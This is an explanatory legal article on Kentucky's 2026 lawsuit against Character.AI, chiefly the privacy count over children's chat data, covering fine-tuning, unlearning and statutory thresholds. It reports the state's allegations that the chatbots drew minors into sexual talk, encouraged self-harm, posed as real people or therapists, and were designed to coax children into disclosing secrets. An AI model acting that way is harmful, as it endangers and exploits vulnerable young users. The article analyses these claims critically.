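# Kentucky's Consumer Data Protection Act claim against Character.AI over children's chatbot conversations

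## What did Kentucky file against Character.AI, and what law is it using?

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, the California company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, and its two founders. Coleman accuses them of exposing children to harm and exploiting what children told the chatbots. One of the suit's five counts relies on the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (the Data Protection Act), a general privacy law that took effect a week earlier. The complaint's claims are allegations that Kentucky must prove.

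### The service and its makers

Character.AI lets people chat with characters whose lines come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Users can choose a ready-made character (a celebrity, a historical figure, a cartoon dog) or build one by supplying a name, a description and some sample dialogue. When a user sends a message, the model uses the character's definition and the chat so far to predict the reply. The service therefore has to use people's conversations to run, whether or not it also keeps them or trains on them. Since June 2024, users have also been able to talk to the characters aloud.

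Character Technologies launched the web version of Character.AI around 16 September 2022 and the phone app around 23 May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The app is free, with a paid tier at $9.99 a month. Coleman says it has over 20 million monthly users, but his source is a third-party statistics site, so the figure is best treated as rough. His office says Kentucky has "tens of thousands" of active users, thousands of them under 18, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

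The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google held back from public release. Coleman sues both men personally. He alleges that each wrote and designed a substantial part of Character.AI's model and took part in, or had the power to control, the practices at issue. He also argues that they knew the risks of such a product from their work at Google, but his chronology on this point is shaky. He says they left Google after a public controversy over LaMDA in June 2022, yet he dates the founding of their company to 2021. Shazeer has since stepped down as chief executive and De Freitas as president. The company has gone into bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have filed a notice in that case asking for protections for users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer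 Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Shortly before the suit, on 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 in late November. So when the Data Protection Act took effect, the company's stated policy already barred minors from the main feature. Coleman replies that a child can still get in by entering a false birthdate, and that the company could drop the policy at any time.

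### The lawsuit

The case is *Commonwealth of Kentucky ex rel. Coleman v. Character Technologies*, No. 26-CI-00029, in the Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court. Judge Phillip Shepherd presides. "Ex rel." here means that the state is the party and the attorney general acts for it.

This is a civil enforcement action, in which the state's chief legal officer asks a court to stop a business practice and penalise the business for it. Nobody faces prison, and the plaintiff is not an injured person seeking compensation. Coleman sues partly under *parens patriae*, an old doctrine that lets a state go to court to protect its residents. He also relies on the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, the state's older general law against unfair, false, misleading or deceptive business practices. That law allows him to sue when he has reason to believe that someone is using, has used or is about to use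 such a practice, and judges a suit to be in the public interest.

Coleman wants a permanent ban on the practices, the surrender of profits and a civil penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation of the Consumer Protection Act. The Kentucky Lantern reported the penalty as $2,000 per count, which would make the total trivial, but a penalty for each violation could add up to a large sum. Coleman also says he is making no claim under federal law, and he argues in advance against moving the case to federal court.

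Much of the complaint concerns safety. Coleman alleges that the chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm, and he cites the suicides of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, both heavy users of the service. His account of the deaths relies on lawsuits the families had brought. The complaint dates the Colorado death to November 2023. LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety* reports that Coleman's office dated it to 2025, which is the year the family sued.

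The public version of the January complaint is partly redacted because Coleman based some of his case on documents that the company gave him during his investigation and marked as confidential. He had agreed to redact that material in anything he filed. Further allegations about self-harm became public on 8 October 2026, when Reuters published *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a report on a new filing by Coleman in the case.

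In the company's first response, a spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern that it was reviewing the allegations and that its restriction on under-18 chats went "much further than the law requires". The spokesperson said the company had been talking with Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that he had chosen to sue.

### Why it was called a first

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first that any state had brought over chatbot harm. Swift (2026), in *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*, more cautiously attributed that claim to Kentucky. The claim seems to hold if read narrowly. Families had been suing Character Technologies since October 2024, while the best-known joint steps by state attorneys general had been letters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky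 Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at O'Melveny, reports that 54 attorneys general wrote to Congress in September 2023, 44 wrote to AI companies in August 2025, and 42 wrote to Character Technologies and others in December 2025, a month before Coleman sued.

The O'Melveny lawyers expected other states to copy Kentucky's legal theories, partly because most states have consumer-protection statutes that could support them. They also noted that Kentucky had hired Motley Rice, a private firm that had played a leading part in the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Motley Rice signed the complaint with Coleman's office. In February 2026, another lawyer, Joanna Forster of Crowell & Moring, predicted a "crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. By 15 October, eight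 states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

### The five counts

1. Count I (Consumer Protection Act): the defendants misled the public about the product's safety for children and used other unfair or deceptive practices.
2. Count II (Consumer Protection Act again): they unfairly collected and exploited children's data.
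3. Count III (Data Protection Act): they collect and process minors' personal data without verifiable parental consent or adequate disclosure.
4. Count IV (two other Kentucky privacy statutes and the state constitution): they gathered and stored children's sensitive data without parental consent or sufficient security.
5. Count V (common law, the body of law that judges have built up case by case): they enriched themselves unjustly from minors' data and from subscription fees, and should give up the proceeds.

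Only Count III depends on the Data Protection Act, but the state complains about conversational data in all five counts. That data includes what users type or say to the chatbots, the chatbots' replies, and the session records. If Count III failed, the state could still pursue its complaints about the same chats under the other four counts.

The two main statutes are easy to confuse, even for specialists. The Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA) and the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (KCDPA) are both in chapter 367 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS), the first starting at section 367.110 and the second at section 367.3611. *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* (Dolen and Pinto, 2026), published the day after the filing, opens by listing deceptive practices and the exploitation of children's data as violations of the Data Protection Act. Those are Counts I and II, which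 the article later assigns correctly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* puts the missing age gates and identity checks under the Data Protection Act, although Coleman pleads them in Count II. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* introduces the new privacy law, then illustrates it with quotations from the first two counts.

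This is partly excusable because Count III adopts every earlier paragraph of the complaint by reference, as counts in American complaints usually do, so the facts about age gates technically belong to it as well. But the two Acts differ in reach and remedy, so moving an allegation from one to the other changes what the state could win by proving it. Coleman can use the Consumer Protection Act against conduct going back to the launch in 2022 and can seek penalties under it, whereas the Data Protection Act did not take effect until 2026.

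### Where the Data Protection Act came from

The Act began as House Bill 15, introduced on 2 February 2024. The House passed it 92–0, the Senate passed an amended version 35–0, and the House approved the Senate's changes 94–0 on 27 March. Governor Andy Beshear signed it on 4 April 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The confusing name came from a Senate floor amendment; before that, the bill had no short title, according to the official record of the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 15* (2024).

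The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims writes in its guide to the new statute, *Kentucky Gallops Into the Privacy Race* (2024), that the Act "largely tracks" Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act as amended. Koley Jessen also finds notable similarities to the Virginia law, which dates from 2021, in *Kentucky Becomes Fifteenth State to Enact Privacy Law*. (The firms disagree on whether Kentucky was the fifteenth or the sixteenth state to pass a comprehensive privacy law.) The Virginia model helps explain why Count III may look like an awkward fit, since Coleman is applying a template for consumer data in general to a product that invites children to confide in it.

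The Kentucky General Assembly has amended the Act twice, and neither change concerns chatbots. *An Act relating to consumer data privacy*, signed on 15 March 2025, mostly adjusted the exemptions for health information and the rules on impact assessments, which are written reviews in which a business weighs the benefits of a use of data against its risks. *An Act relating to data privacy*, signed on 13 April 2026, adds a consent rule for data about what people watch on smart televisions. That amendment takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the index to the *Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2026) lists only two sections of the Act with new versions due on that date.

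The Kentucky General Assembly's *Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024) gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the Act and rules out private lawsuits, so a parent who believes a company has misused a child's chats cannot sue under this law. Coleman's suit was his office's first under the Act, as Dolen and Pinto point out. When he filed it, no court had ruled on the Act in an enforcement case.

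### The terms that matter for Count III

The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629* defines personal data as any information "linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition excludes publicly available information and data that nobody could reasonably link to a person. Most of the Act's duties fall on controllers, meaning those who decide, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. Character Technologies is the obvious candidate for controller because it runs the service and decides what happens to the chats.

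Kentucky's Data Protection Act takes its definition of "child" from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting personal information online from children under 13. COPPA generally requires a business to notify a parent and get the parent's permission before collecting that information. Coleman does not sue under COPPA, but its rules still bear on the case because the Data Protection Act refers controllers to them for handling a young child's data. The age limit also makes Count III narrower than the rest of the complaint might suggest. The two young people whose deaths Coleman cites were 13 and 14 when they died, too old to count as children under the Data Protection Act.

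In Count III, Coleman asks for a declaratory judgment and an injunction. A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights and duties without awarding money. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one risks further penalties. Coleman does not request a fine in this count.

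## What does the complaint say the company did with children's conversations?

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleges that Character Technologies stored children's chats, designed its chatbots to get children to reveal more, used what they revealed to improve its language model and make money, and did not disclose this. These allegations are spread across several parts of a 151-paragraph filing. The complaint describes the collection most clearly in its argument that a Kentucky court can hear the case. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen data) comes up in Count I, and most of the rest is in Count II. Count III, the privacy count, describes the conduct in a single sentence, paragraph 138, which refers to "minors' personal data" and mentions neither chats nor training.

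### What the company collected

In paragraph 36, Coleman alleges that the defendants "collect, store, and process" Kentucky residents' personal and behavioural data for product analytics, personalisation and monetisation. His examples are chat content, session metrics such as the length of a visit, and the ages users declared at sign-up, whether true or not. Paragraph 141, in Count IV, is more specific about children and lists chat logs, emotional disclosures and health-related statements.

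Coleman uses paragraph 36 to argue that a California company does enough business in Kentucky for a Kentucky court to have power over it, and he cites no document for the paragraph. He may not need one to show that the company collected users' chats, since the service cannot run without them. In March 2025 the company announced Parental Insights, a report for parents showing a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each. The company could not have produced that report without collecting session metrics on individual minors. Coleman objects in paragraph 111 that the report left out the content of the chats, so a parent could learn that a child had spent two hours with a character but not what they had talked about.

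Attorneys general from other states have since listed more types of data in a notice they filed in the bankruptcy case in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the list covers account details, the text of conversations and audio calls, behavioural data, device identifiers and subscribers' payment information. The audio calls are a notable addition, as Coleman's paragraphs on data do not mention voice. The Illinois Attorney General, who joined the notice, describes some of the chats as private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

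Coleman cites an August 2025 press report that users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting with the characters. He also cites a figure of 20 million monthly users, which works out to an average of roughly 100 minutes a month each. Both figures are second-hand, and the average doesn't show how much heavy users chat, but even an average user would leave a long written record within a year.

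### How the design is supposed to draw out secrets

In the complaint's best-known line about data, Coleman writes that the product induces users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions". The line is in paragraph 52, which opens his argument that the chatbots are "Defective by Design". The motives he gives in that paragraph are growth and product development, and he does not say there that the company wanted the secrets for their own sake. A reader could easily take the line for the heart of the privacy claim, because The Record and Frankfurt Kurnit both quoted it near the top of their accounts of a suit under Kentucky's data protection law.

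He comes closer to saying so in Count II. In paragraph 130 he alleges that the defendants knew their friendly, emotionally responsive chatbots would attract and keep underage users, including children under 13. In paragraph 131 he adds that they had no effective age gates, parental consent or identity checks. Paragraph 132 alleges that "as a result" children in Kentucky "were induced to disclose" names, ages, preferences and facts about their feelings or health through extended conversations.

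Read together, these paragraphs present human-like design as itself a way of collecting data, which differs from the usual complaint that a company gathered too much. A sign-up form that asked a ten-year-old what she worries about at night would look odd, and a parent might notice it, but a chatbot playing a cartoon character can ask the same thing in passing, and the answer goes into the same stored record. On this view, the company cannot excuse itself by saying the child volunteered the information, because it built the chatbot that made volunteering it feel natural.

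The theory is true only if young people confide in chatbots and do so because the chatbots seem human.

Coleman cites some evidence that children tell chatbots sensitive things. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, 72% of teenagers reported using AI companions and 12% reported using them for emotional or mental health support. The 12% figure is more relevant, since it is hard to get emotional support without saying what is wrong. He also cites an October 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. The two deaths described in the complaint show how serious the disclosures can be. According to a *60 Minutes* broadcast that Coleman cites, the Colorado girl mentioned her suicidal intentions to the chatbots 55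 times. But Coleman chose those two cases because of how they ended, so they cannot show how common such disclosures are.

The surveys also have limits. They rely on what young people reported about themselves, and they cover AI companions or AI in general rather than Character.AI specifically. None of the figures Coleman cites from them measures what anyone disclosed. The Common Sense survey covered only teenagers, who fall outside the Data Protection Act's definition of a child because they are at least 13. Coleman offers no survey evidence about children under 13, the age group that matters most to Count III.

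The second claim is harder to prove. Coleman's best source is a June 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them, and that young people are likely to put more trust in characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. That fits the theory, but trusting a chatbot's advice is different from telling it secrets. To show that the human-like design causes the disclosures, one would want to compare how much similar groups of children reveal to a chatty, affectionate character and to a plain assistant, but Coleman cites no such comparison.

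Coleman alleges in paragraph 67 that the design deceives users into believing that a chatbot is a real person. Some users clearly did wonder, since he quotes the line "Characters are good at pretending to be real" from a company help page for people who suspected that somebody was reading their chats. But he does not address the possibility that people may confide in a chatbot because they think it is not a person and so won't be shocked or tell their friends. If most children open up because they know that nobody is there, the deception allegation is weaker. The data allegation would remain, because the company would still be storing things the child thought no person would see.

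Megan Garcia, the mother of the Florida boy, sued the company in 2024. Her written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025 similarly described chatbot "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). This is a litigant's accusation, but memory does connect the two halves of Coleman's theory. A chatbot seems more like a friend when it brings up last week's troubles, and it can only do so if the system has kept a record of them.

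### What the company gained from the chats

In paragraph 133, Coleman alleges that the defendants "collected, stored, analyzed, and monetized" the content of the conversations, including engagement metrics, behavioural cues and emotional disclosures. He says they did this to train and improve the company's language model and to generate subscription revenue.

The only income from users that Coleman identifies in the public complaint is subscription fees. He says in Count V that users supplied "a monetizable audience". The word "monetized" may suggest that the company sold children's secrets to advertisers or data brokers, but he does not allege that anywhere in the public complaint.

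Coleman doesn't explain how a child's disclosures lead to a $9.99 subscription. Memory is again one plausible link. He notes in paragraph 35 that the paid tier offers expanded memory, and a user who has told a character a great deal has a reason to pay for it to remember more. Training is a less direct link, since a model that has learned from millions of chats may hold people's attention better. By Coleman's account, Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina described a similar loop in a *60 Minutes* interview, saying that the design of such systems uses children's data to keep them engaged for as long as possible.

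Coleman also mentions the company's income from licensing its language model to Google in 2024. If the company had trained that model on users' conversations, part of Google's payment would have been for the resulting improvement, but Coleman does not allege this. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

### "Participatory finetuning"

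The most detailed allegation about training is in Count I, among the alleged deceptive practices. In paragraph 122, Coleman accuses the defendants of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune their model, which he calls a form of unconsented "participatory finetuning". In paragraph 123, he alleges that they concealed material facts about their use of children's data and failed to disclose that they were using it to improve the model and generate subscription revenue.

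Coleman puts "participatory finetuning" in quotation marks but gives no source. The name is odd, since participation normally implies that people know they are taking part. The more important word is "retroactively", which suggests that people typed their messages to chat with a character and the company later used the stored messages for another purpose. Coleman does not say which chats the company used, when it used them, or for which version of the model.

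Training on a chat is different from using it to reply. When a chatbot mentions a user's dog by name, the software has normally fed the earlier message back into the model along with the new one. The model itself has not changed, and if the company deletes the earlier message, the dog's name will not come up again. Fine-tuning changes the model. Suppose a 12-year-old tells a character that she hates her new school, and the company decides to train on the exchange. It would go roughly like this:

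1. An engineer copies the stored chat, along with many others, into a training set. Software usually filters the set first, dropping spam and very short chats and perhaps removing names and phone numbers.
2. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model processes the conversation up to a certain point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
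4. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really did come next. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the real token becomes more likely.
5. The program repeats this across the whole set.

In symbols, for a chat made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the program tries to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

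where θ stands for the weights, p_θ is the probability the model assigns, and the sum runs over the tokens being learned. Developers often count only the chatbot's lines in that sum, so that the model learns how to answer the child and not how to talk like her. Her words still affect the result, because the model conditions its predictions on them. Each adjustment is tiny: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

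A company can also train a model using users' behaviour. If users often ask for a different reply, or leave after a certain kind of reply, that indicates which replies they prefer. Developers can train the model to favour replies that users rate highly or that keep them talking. Coleman alleges that the training data included engagement metrics and behavioural cues, so the complaint covers this method too. Children's reactions could therefore change the model even if it wasn't trained on their words.

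Fine-tuning mostly changes a model's manner, such as how well it stays in character, how long its replies are, and how it responds to someone who is upset. Its vocabulary and general knowledge stay much the same. The changes affect everyone who uses that model, not just the child whose chats helped produce them.

### Why one child's chats are hard to remove

The company can easily delete the stored chat, provided that it also finds the copies in its backups and training sets. Removing the chat's effect on the model's weights is harder, because no particular group of weights holds the 12-year-old's conversation. Training on her chat changed a great many weights very slightly, as did training on every other chat, and each change depended on the changes before it. The company therefore cannot work out her chat's contribution afterwards and subtract it.

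The dependable method is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before her chats were used, this time leaving them out. This may be affordable for one small round of fine-tuning. It is much less affordable if the company has since built several newer models on the old one, or used the old one to write training examples for them. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing certain material. It is difficult to show that these methods have removed the material rather than just made it harder to bring out, because testers can only try the prompts they think of.

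One chat with a child, among the millions in a training set, will usually leave nothing in the model that anybody could recover. The risk of recovery is greater for distinctive text that appears many times in the training set, such as a name and address that a user repeats in chat after chat.

Before any of this, Character.AI would also have to identify whose chats to remove. Bot Mutiny reports that the states think it likely that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data". If an 11-year-old signed up as a 21-year-old, a search for children's chats would miss hers. The states want every user to have a chance to delete their data before any sale. That would avoid the need to sort users by age, but it would not change model weights already trained on the data.

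### What the company had told its users

The company's privacy policy is the obvious place to test paragraph 123's allegation of concealment, because that is where a business publicly tells people what it collects and why. Coleman quotes the company's safety pages, blog posts and interviews at length, but he quotes no privacy policy in the public version of the complaint, which is a strange omission when alleging concealment.

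Much depends on when the company first disclosed in its policy that it might train on chats. If that disclosure was already in force when a child typed a message, the company can answer that it disclosed the practice. Coleman would then have to argue that a child would learn nothing from a sentence in a long legal document, or that no parent ever saw it. If the company added the sentence later, "retroactively" would fairly describe what happened to the older chats. The service launched in 2022, so the policies of 2025 and 2026 can't establish what the company had told its first users.

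The policy has already become an issue in the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny reports that it does not rule out transferring users' data. The states want any buyer to agree not to train on chat content "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented". The word "validly" leaves room to argue that a child's click on "I agree" is not valid consent.

### The sealed complaint and the 21.6 million accounts

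Coleman blacked out parts of the January complaint because he had a confidentiality agreement with the company and because Kentucky law lets an attorney general publish information from a consumer-protection investigation only as law enforcement requires. Along with the redacted complaint, he filed a motion asking the judge to accept the full text under a conditional seal.

Coleman asked for the seal rather half-heartedly. He argued that disclosure might make witnesses and companies reluctant to hand over documents in future investigations, but he took no position on whether the redacted material should stay hidden. He reserved the right to challenge the redactions and said he would ask the defendants to consent to a less redacted version. His draft order also treated the seal as temporary, lasting until the court could decide whether the company's confidentiality labels were proper.

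Nine months later, on 7 October 2026, Coleman filed the unredacted text, and his office shared it with Reuters. The company filed for bankruptcy five days later.

The redactions had covered passages on user numbers and age checks, examples of harmful chats, and messages that users and a reporter had sent the company. The paragraphs about inducement, training and concealment had been readable since January. The unsealing therefore added more to the safety case than to the data case. Horwitz reports that the full text describes harmful exchanges from 2025 and that, according to the filing, at least some of the users were children. He notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

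That uncertainty also affects the data allegations. Coleman said in January that his complaint included quotations and screenshots from the company's confidential documents, and he had blacked out the chat examples. The transcripts therefore probably came from the company, which would be good evidence that it kept at least some conversations. But any that came from testers would not be evidence of what real children disclosed.

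The user figures became public indirectly. Bot Mutiny reports that the states, in their October notice, cited Kentucky's complaint for the statement that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18. In the redacted complaint, the numbers were probably in paragraph 33, which was entirely blacked out and which Coleman follows with a reference to "those accounts", or in paragraph 66, where the only legible words before the redaction are "As of March 2025".

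The 21.6 million figure is a running total of accounts opened, while the 20 million figure is the number of monthly users. The total is larger than the number of people using the service in any one month because one person can open several accounts, and some owners will have tried the app once and never come back.

The 2.1 million accounts, close to a tenth of the total, are those whose owners entered an age under 18. According to Coleman, the company relied entirely on declared ages until late 2025, so a child who claimed to be an adult would be counted as one, and the true number of minors' accounts is probably higher. Bot Mutiny's summary of the notice gives no separate number for children under 13, the only users whose data is sensitive under the Data Protection Act because of their age. Coleman alleges in paragraph 32 that the defendants track usage by age group, "including declared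 minors and children under 13", but such records may not prove that the company knew a user's age.

The totals also don't show how many of the accounts were in Kentucky. The state has about 1.35% of the US population, so if Kentuckians signed up at the national rate, they would have opened roughly 290,000 of the accounts, about 28,000 of them with a declared age under 18. Coleman's office told the Kentucky Lantern that the state had tens of thousands of active users, including thousands of minors. The rough estimate from population is compatible with those figures, since many people who open an account soon stop using it.

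## Which chatbot conversations does the Data Protection Act cover?

The Data Protection Act applies only to businesses that handle many people's data, so whether it covers Character Technologies depends partly on how many Kentuckians use Character.AI. If the company handles enough people's data, the Act covers almost everything a Kentuckian types to a chatbot. It gives extra protection to a short list of sensitive subjects, and a message about despair may not qualify.

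### Is the company large enough?

KRS 367.3613, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Application* section, covers "persons" who do business in Kentucky or target its residents. The word includes companies, as LexBlog (2026) notes. During a calendar year, the person must also control or process the personal data of either:

- at least 100,000 consumers, or
- at least 25,000 consumers, while making more than half of its gross revenue from selling personal data.

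Character Technologies seems to do business in Kentucky. It sells subscriptions there and registered with the state in August 2023. The Kentucky Attorney General says the state revoked that registration in October 2024 because the company had not filed its annual report, but that doesn't mean the company stopped serving Kentuckians.

Coleman cannot rely on the 25,000-consumer threshold on the facts he has alleged, because it applies only to companies that sell personal data. KRS 367.3611(27) defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money with a third party, and he alleges no such exchange. He therefore has to meet the 100,000-consumer threshold.

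WKMS (2026) quoted Attorney General Coleman's office as saying that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians "actively log on", which, taken literally, is fewer than 100,000. WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety* reports that officials thought the number could be higher because the service did not verify ages. The number of minors may be higher for that reason, but the total would not be, because it already includes children who pose as adults.

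The count should probably include everyone whose data the company still stores, not only active users, because processing includes storage under KRS 367.3611(21). A woman who tried the app in 2023 and never came back still counts in 2026 if the company has kept her chats. The estimate of roughly 290,000 Kentucky accounts by March 2025, which assumes sign-ups at the national rate, is therefore a better starting point. The total would be below 100,000 people only if Kentuckians had averaged about three accounts each or signed up at about a third of the national rate, or if the company had deleted a lot of old data. Some people do open spare accounts, but people also opened new accounts after March 2025, so the company probably meets the threshold.

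That is an inference from national figures, and Coleman seems to draw a similar one. He argues in paragraph 34 that the company's accounts "necessarily include Kentucky residents" because its databases cover the whole US market, which suggests he had no count for Kentucky. He never mentions the threshold in Count III, although he will have to prove the company meets it if the company disputes this. The company's own records should nearly settle the question.

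Under KRS 367.3611(7), a consumer is a Kentucky resident acting as an individual and not for business or work. There is no minimum age. Each person counts as one consumer, regardless of how many accounts, visits or devices they have, and people who share a device count separately. A visitor without an account counts only if the company holds information that it can reasonably link to that person. The complaint's figure of 180 million monthly visitors is therefore of little use for counting consumers, since it comes from a third-party statistics site, isn't limited to Kentucky, and may well count visits instead of people.

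The section does not specify which calendar year to use, and Coleman sued on 8 January 2026. The choice of year should make little difference if storage counts, because the company would have been storing its old users' data on 1 January.

Count III is weaker against the two founders. An individual can be a controller, but Horwitz reports that Google rehired both men in 2024, and it is hard to see what either was still deciding about Character.AI's chats in January 2026.

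None of the Act's exemptions obviously fits the company. The exempt organisations include banks, universities and non-profits. The Act also exempts health records, but only those that a health care provider keeps because of a professional relationship. That exemption would cover a real therapist's notes, but it does not cover chats with the chatbots that Coleman complains call themselves psychologists or therapists.

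### When is a chat log personal data?

A private chat log will usually meet the "linked or reasonably linkable" test in KRS 367.3611(19), because the company has to store it under a user's account. Subsection (16) requires only that the person "can be readily identified directly or indirectly". A username such as moonfox09 doesn't directly identify the user, but the company may also hold an email address, a device identifier or a payment record for the same account, and any of those could identify the user indirectly.

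Invented names are common on a service built for role-play. Coleman describes the deaths of two young people, a boy who chatted as a character called Jaeden Targaryen and a girl who called herself Kintoru. Such names would not take a chat log outside the Act, because subsection (25) treats pseudonymous data as a kind of personal data. Pseudonymous data is data that a business cannot attribute to a specific person without additional information that it keeps separately and protects.

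The exclusion for de-identified data is strict, because it does not apply if anyone could reasonably link the data to a person, or even to a person's device. Software that strips names and phone numbers from a training set may not meet this standard. If a user writes that she is the only girl on the wrestling team at a named high school, anyone who knows the school can work out who she is. Chats often contain such details, and a filter that looks for names will miss many of them.

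The Act also excludes publicly available information. This includes information a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. Character.AI added a social feed in August 2025. If a user posts part of a chat there for everyone to see, that part may lose the Act's protection, but the rest of the chat does not become public.

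The definition of personal data covers "any information" linked to a person, whether the user or the model wrote it. A reply such as "I'm sorry your dad moved out" repeats a fact about the user's family. Even a line about a dragon is linked to the user once the company stores it in her account, though a court might hesitate to call it her personal data.

The same reasoning applies to what software infers about a user, for example that she is lonely or prefers romantic stories. The Act's definition of targeted advertising refers to personal data "obtained or inferred" from someone's activities, so lawmakers evidently thought an inference could be personal data.

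But that phrase also creates a problem for users who want to delete inferences. KRS 367.3615, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Consumer rights request* section, lets a consumer have a controller delete data "provided by or obtained about" her. The company could argue that an inference is neither, because lawmakers listed "obtained" and "inferred" separately elsewhere. A user could reply that "obtained" is an ordinary word, and that a company obtains a conclusion about someone by working it out. That reply seems to me to fit the law's purpose better than its text, but no court has decided the point.

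A fine-tuned model is a harder case because one ordinary chat usually leaves nothing recoverable in its weights. The weights would come closer to meeting the definition if testers could get the model to reproduce a user's name and address.

### What must the company do with the chats?

Most of a controller's duties are in KRS 367.3617, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Limitations on the collection and use of personal data by a controller*. The accusation in Count III, in paragraph 138 of the complaint, mentions only verifiable parental consent and "adequate disclosures".

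| Duty | Section | Does Count III invoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary | 367.3617(1)(a) | No |
| Get consent for an incompatible new purpose | 367.3617(1)(b) | No |
| Keep data reasonably secure | 367.3617(1)(c) | No |
| Get consent for sensitive data, or follow COPPA for a known child's | 367.3617(1)(e) | Yes, but only for minors' data |
| Give a clear privacy notice | 367.3617(3) | Possibly |
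| Answer requests to see, correct, delete or copy data | 367.3615 | No |
| Assess risky processing in writing | 367.3621 | No |

The claim may cover the privacy notice that every controller owes consumers, but "adequate disclosures" could instead mean the notice that COPPA requires for parents. Dolen and Pinto read it as the notice to parents. In paragraph 137, Coleman cites only the Act's definitions section and COPPA. He never cites section 3617, which sets out the duties, although the count's heading refers to section 3611 "et seq." ("and what follows"). Count III also adopts the earlier factual allegations, so a judge might read it more broadly.

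The limit on collection is hard to apply to a chatbot. A business designing a form can leave out a question about mental health, but a chat box accepts whatever the user types. Coleman's theory that the characters draw out secrets would help him, since a company that designs a character to ask about a child's feelings is partly choosing what it collects. The company could reply that people come to a companion chatbot for emotional conversation, so it must collect that information. It would also point out that the Act measures necessity against the purposes a company has disclosed, which favors companies that word their notices broadly. The duty also limits only collection, and section 3617 sets no deadline for a controller to delete old chats.

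The Act requires security suited to the "volume and nature" of the data, so millions of private conversations should require stronger security than a mailing list. Coleman alleges insufficient security in Count IV, but the public complaint describes no leak.

The privacy notice must be "reasonably accessible, clear, and meaningful". It must state what kinds of data the company processes and why, what kinds it shares and with what kinds of third parties, and how consumers can make requests about their data. It would have to mention chat content and its use in training in some form.

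A user can ask to see her personal data, correct it or delete it. She can also ask for a copy in a portable format, but only of data that she "previously provided" to the company. A copy could therefore contain her messages without the chatbot's replies. Her right to see her data isn't limited to what she provided, although the company can withhold trade secrets. The company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 when reasonably necessary. It can't use its terms of service to make users give up these rights.

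A parent can make these requests for a child under 13, but the section doesn't give parents the same right over a teenager's data. Even for a younger child, the company can refuse a request that it cannot authenticate with commercially reasonable efforts, and a parent may struggle to prove that an account with an invented name and a false birthdate belongs to her child.

The Act doesn't give users a right to opt out of having their chats used for training. They can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that contributes to decisions about matters such as lending, housing or health care, but fine-tuning a chatbot is ordinarily none of these. The closest alternative is to have a chat deleted, which doesn't undo any training the company has already done on it.

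The newest duty is to assess risks in writing. Under section 3621, which the Kentucky General Assembly last amended in 2025, a controller must assess any processing of sensitive data and any processing with a heightened risk of harm to consumers. It must also assess profiling with a reasonably foreseeable risk of, for example, physical injury or an offensive intrusion into private affairs. The attorney general can demand to see the results, but the public cannot.

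The assessment duty applies to processing activities "created or generated on or after June 1, 2026", so Coleman could not have used it in January. Character.AI's basic chat service dates from 2022, and the company might argue that the duty never applies to it. The state would answer that a new model or feature is a new activity. If the company is right, services that began before the cutoff would escape assessment unless they changed.

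### Can the company train on old chats?

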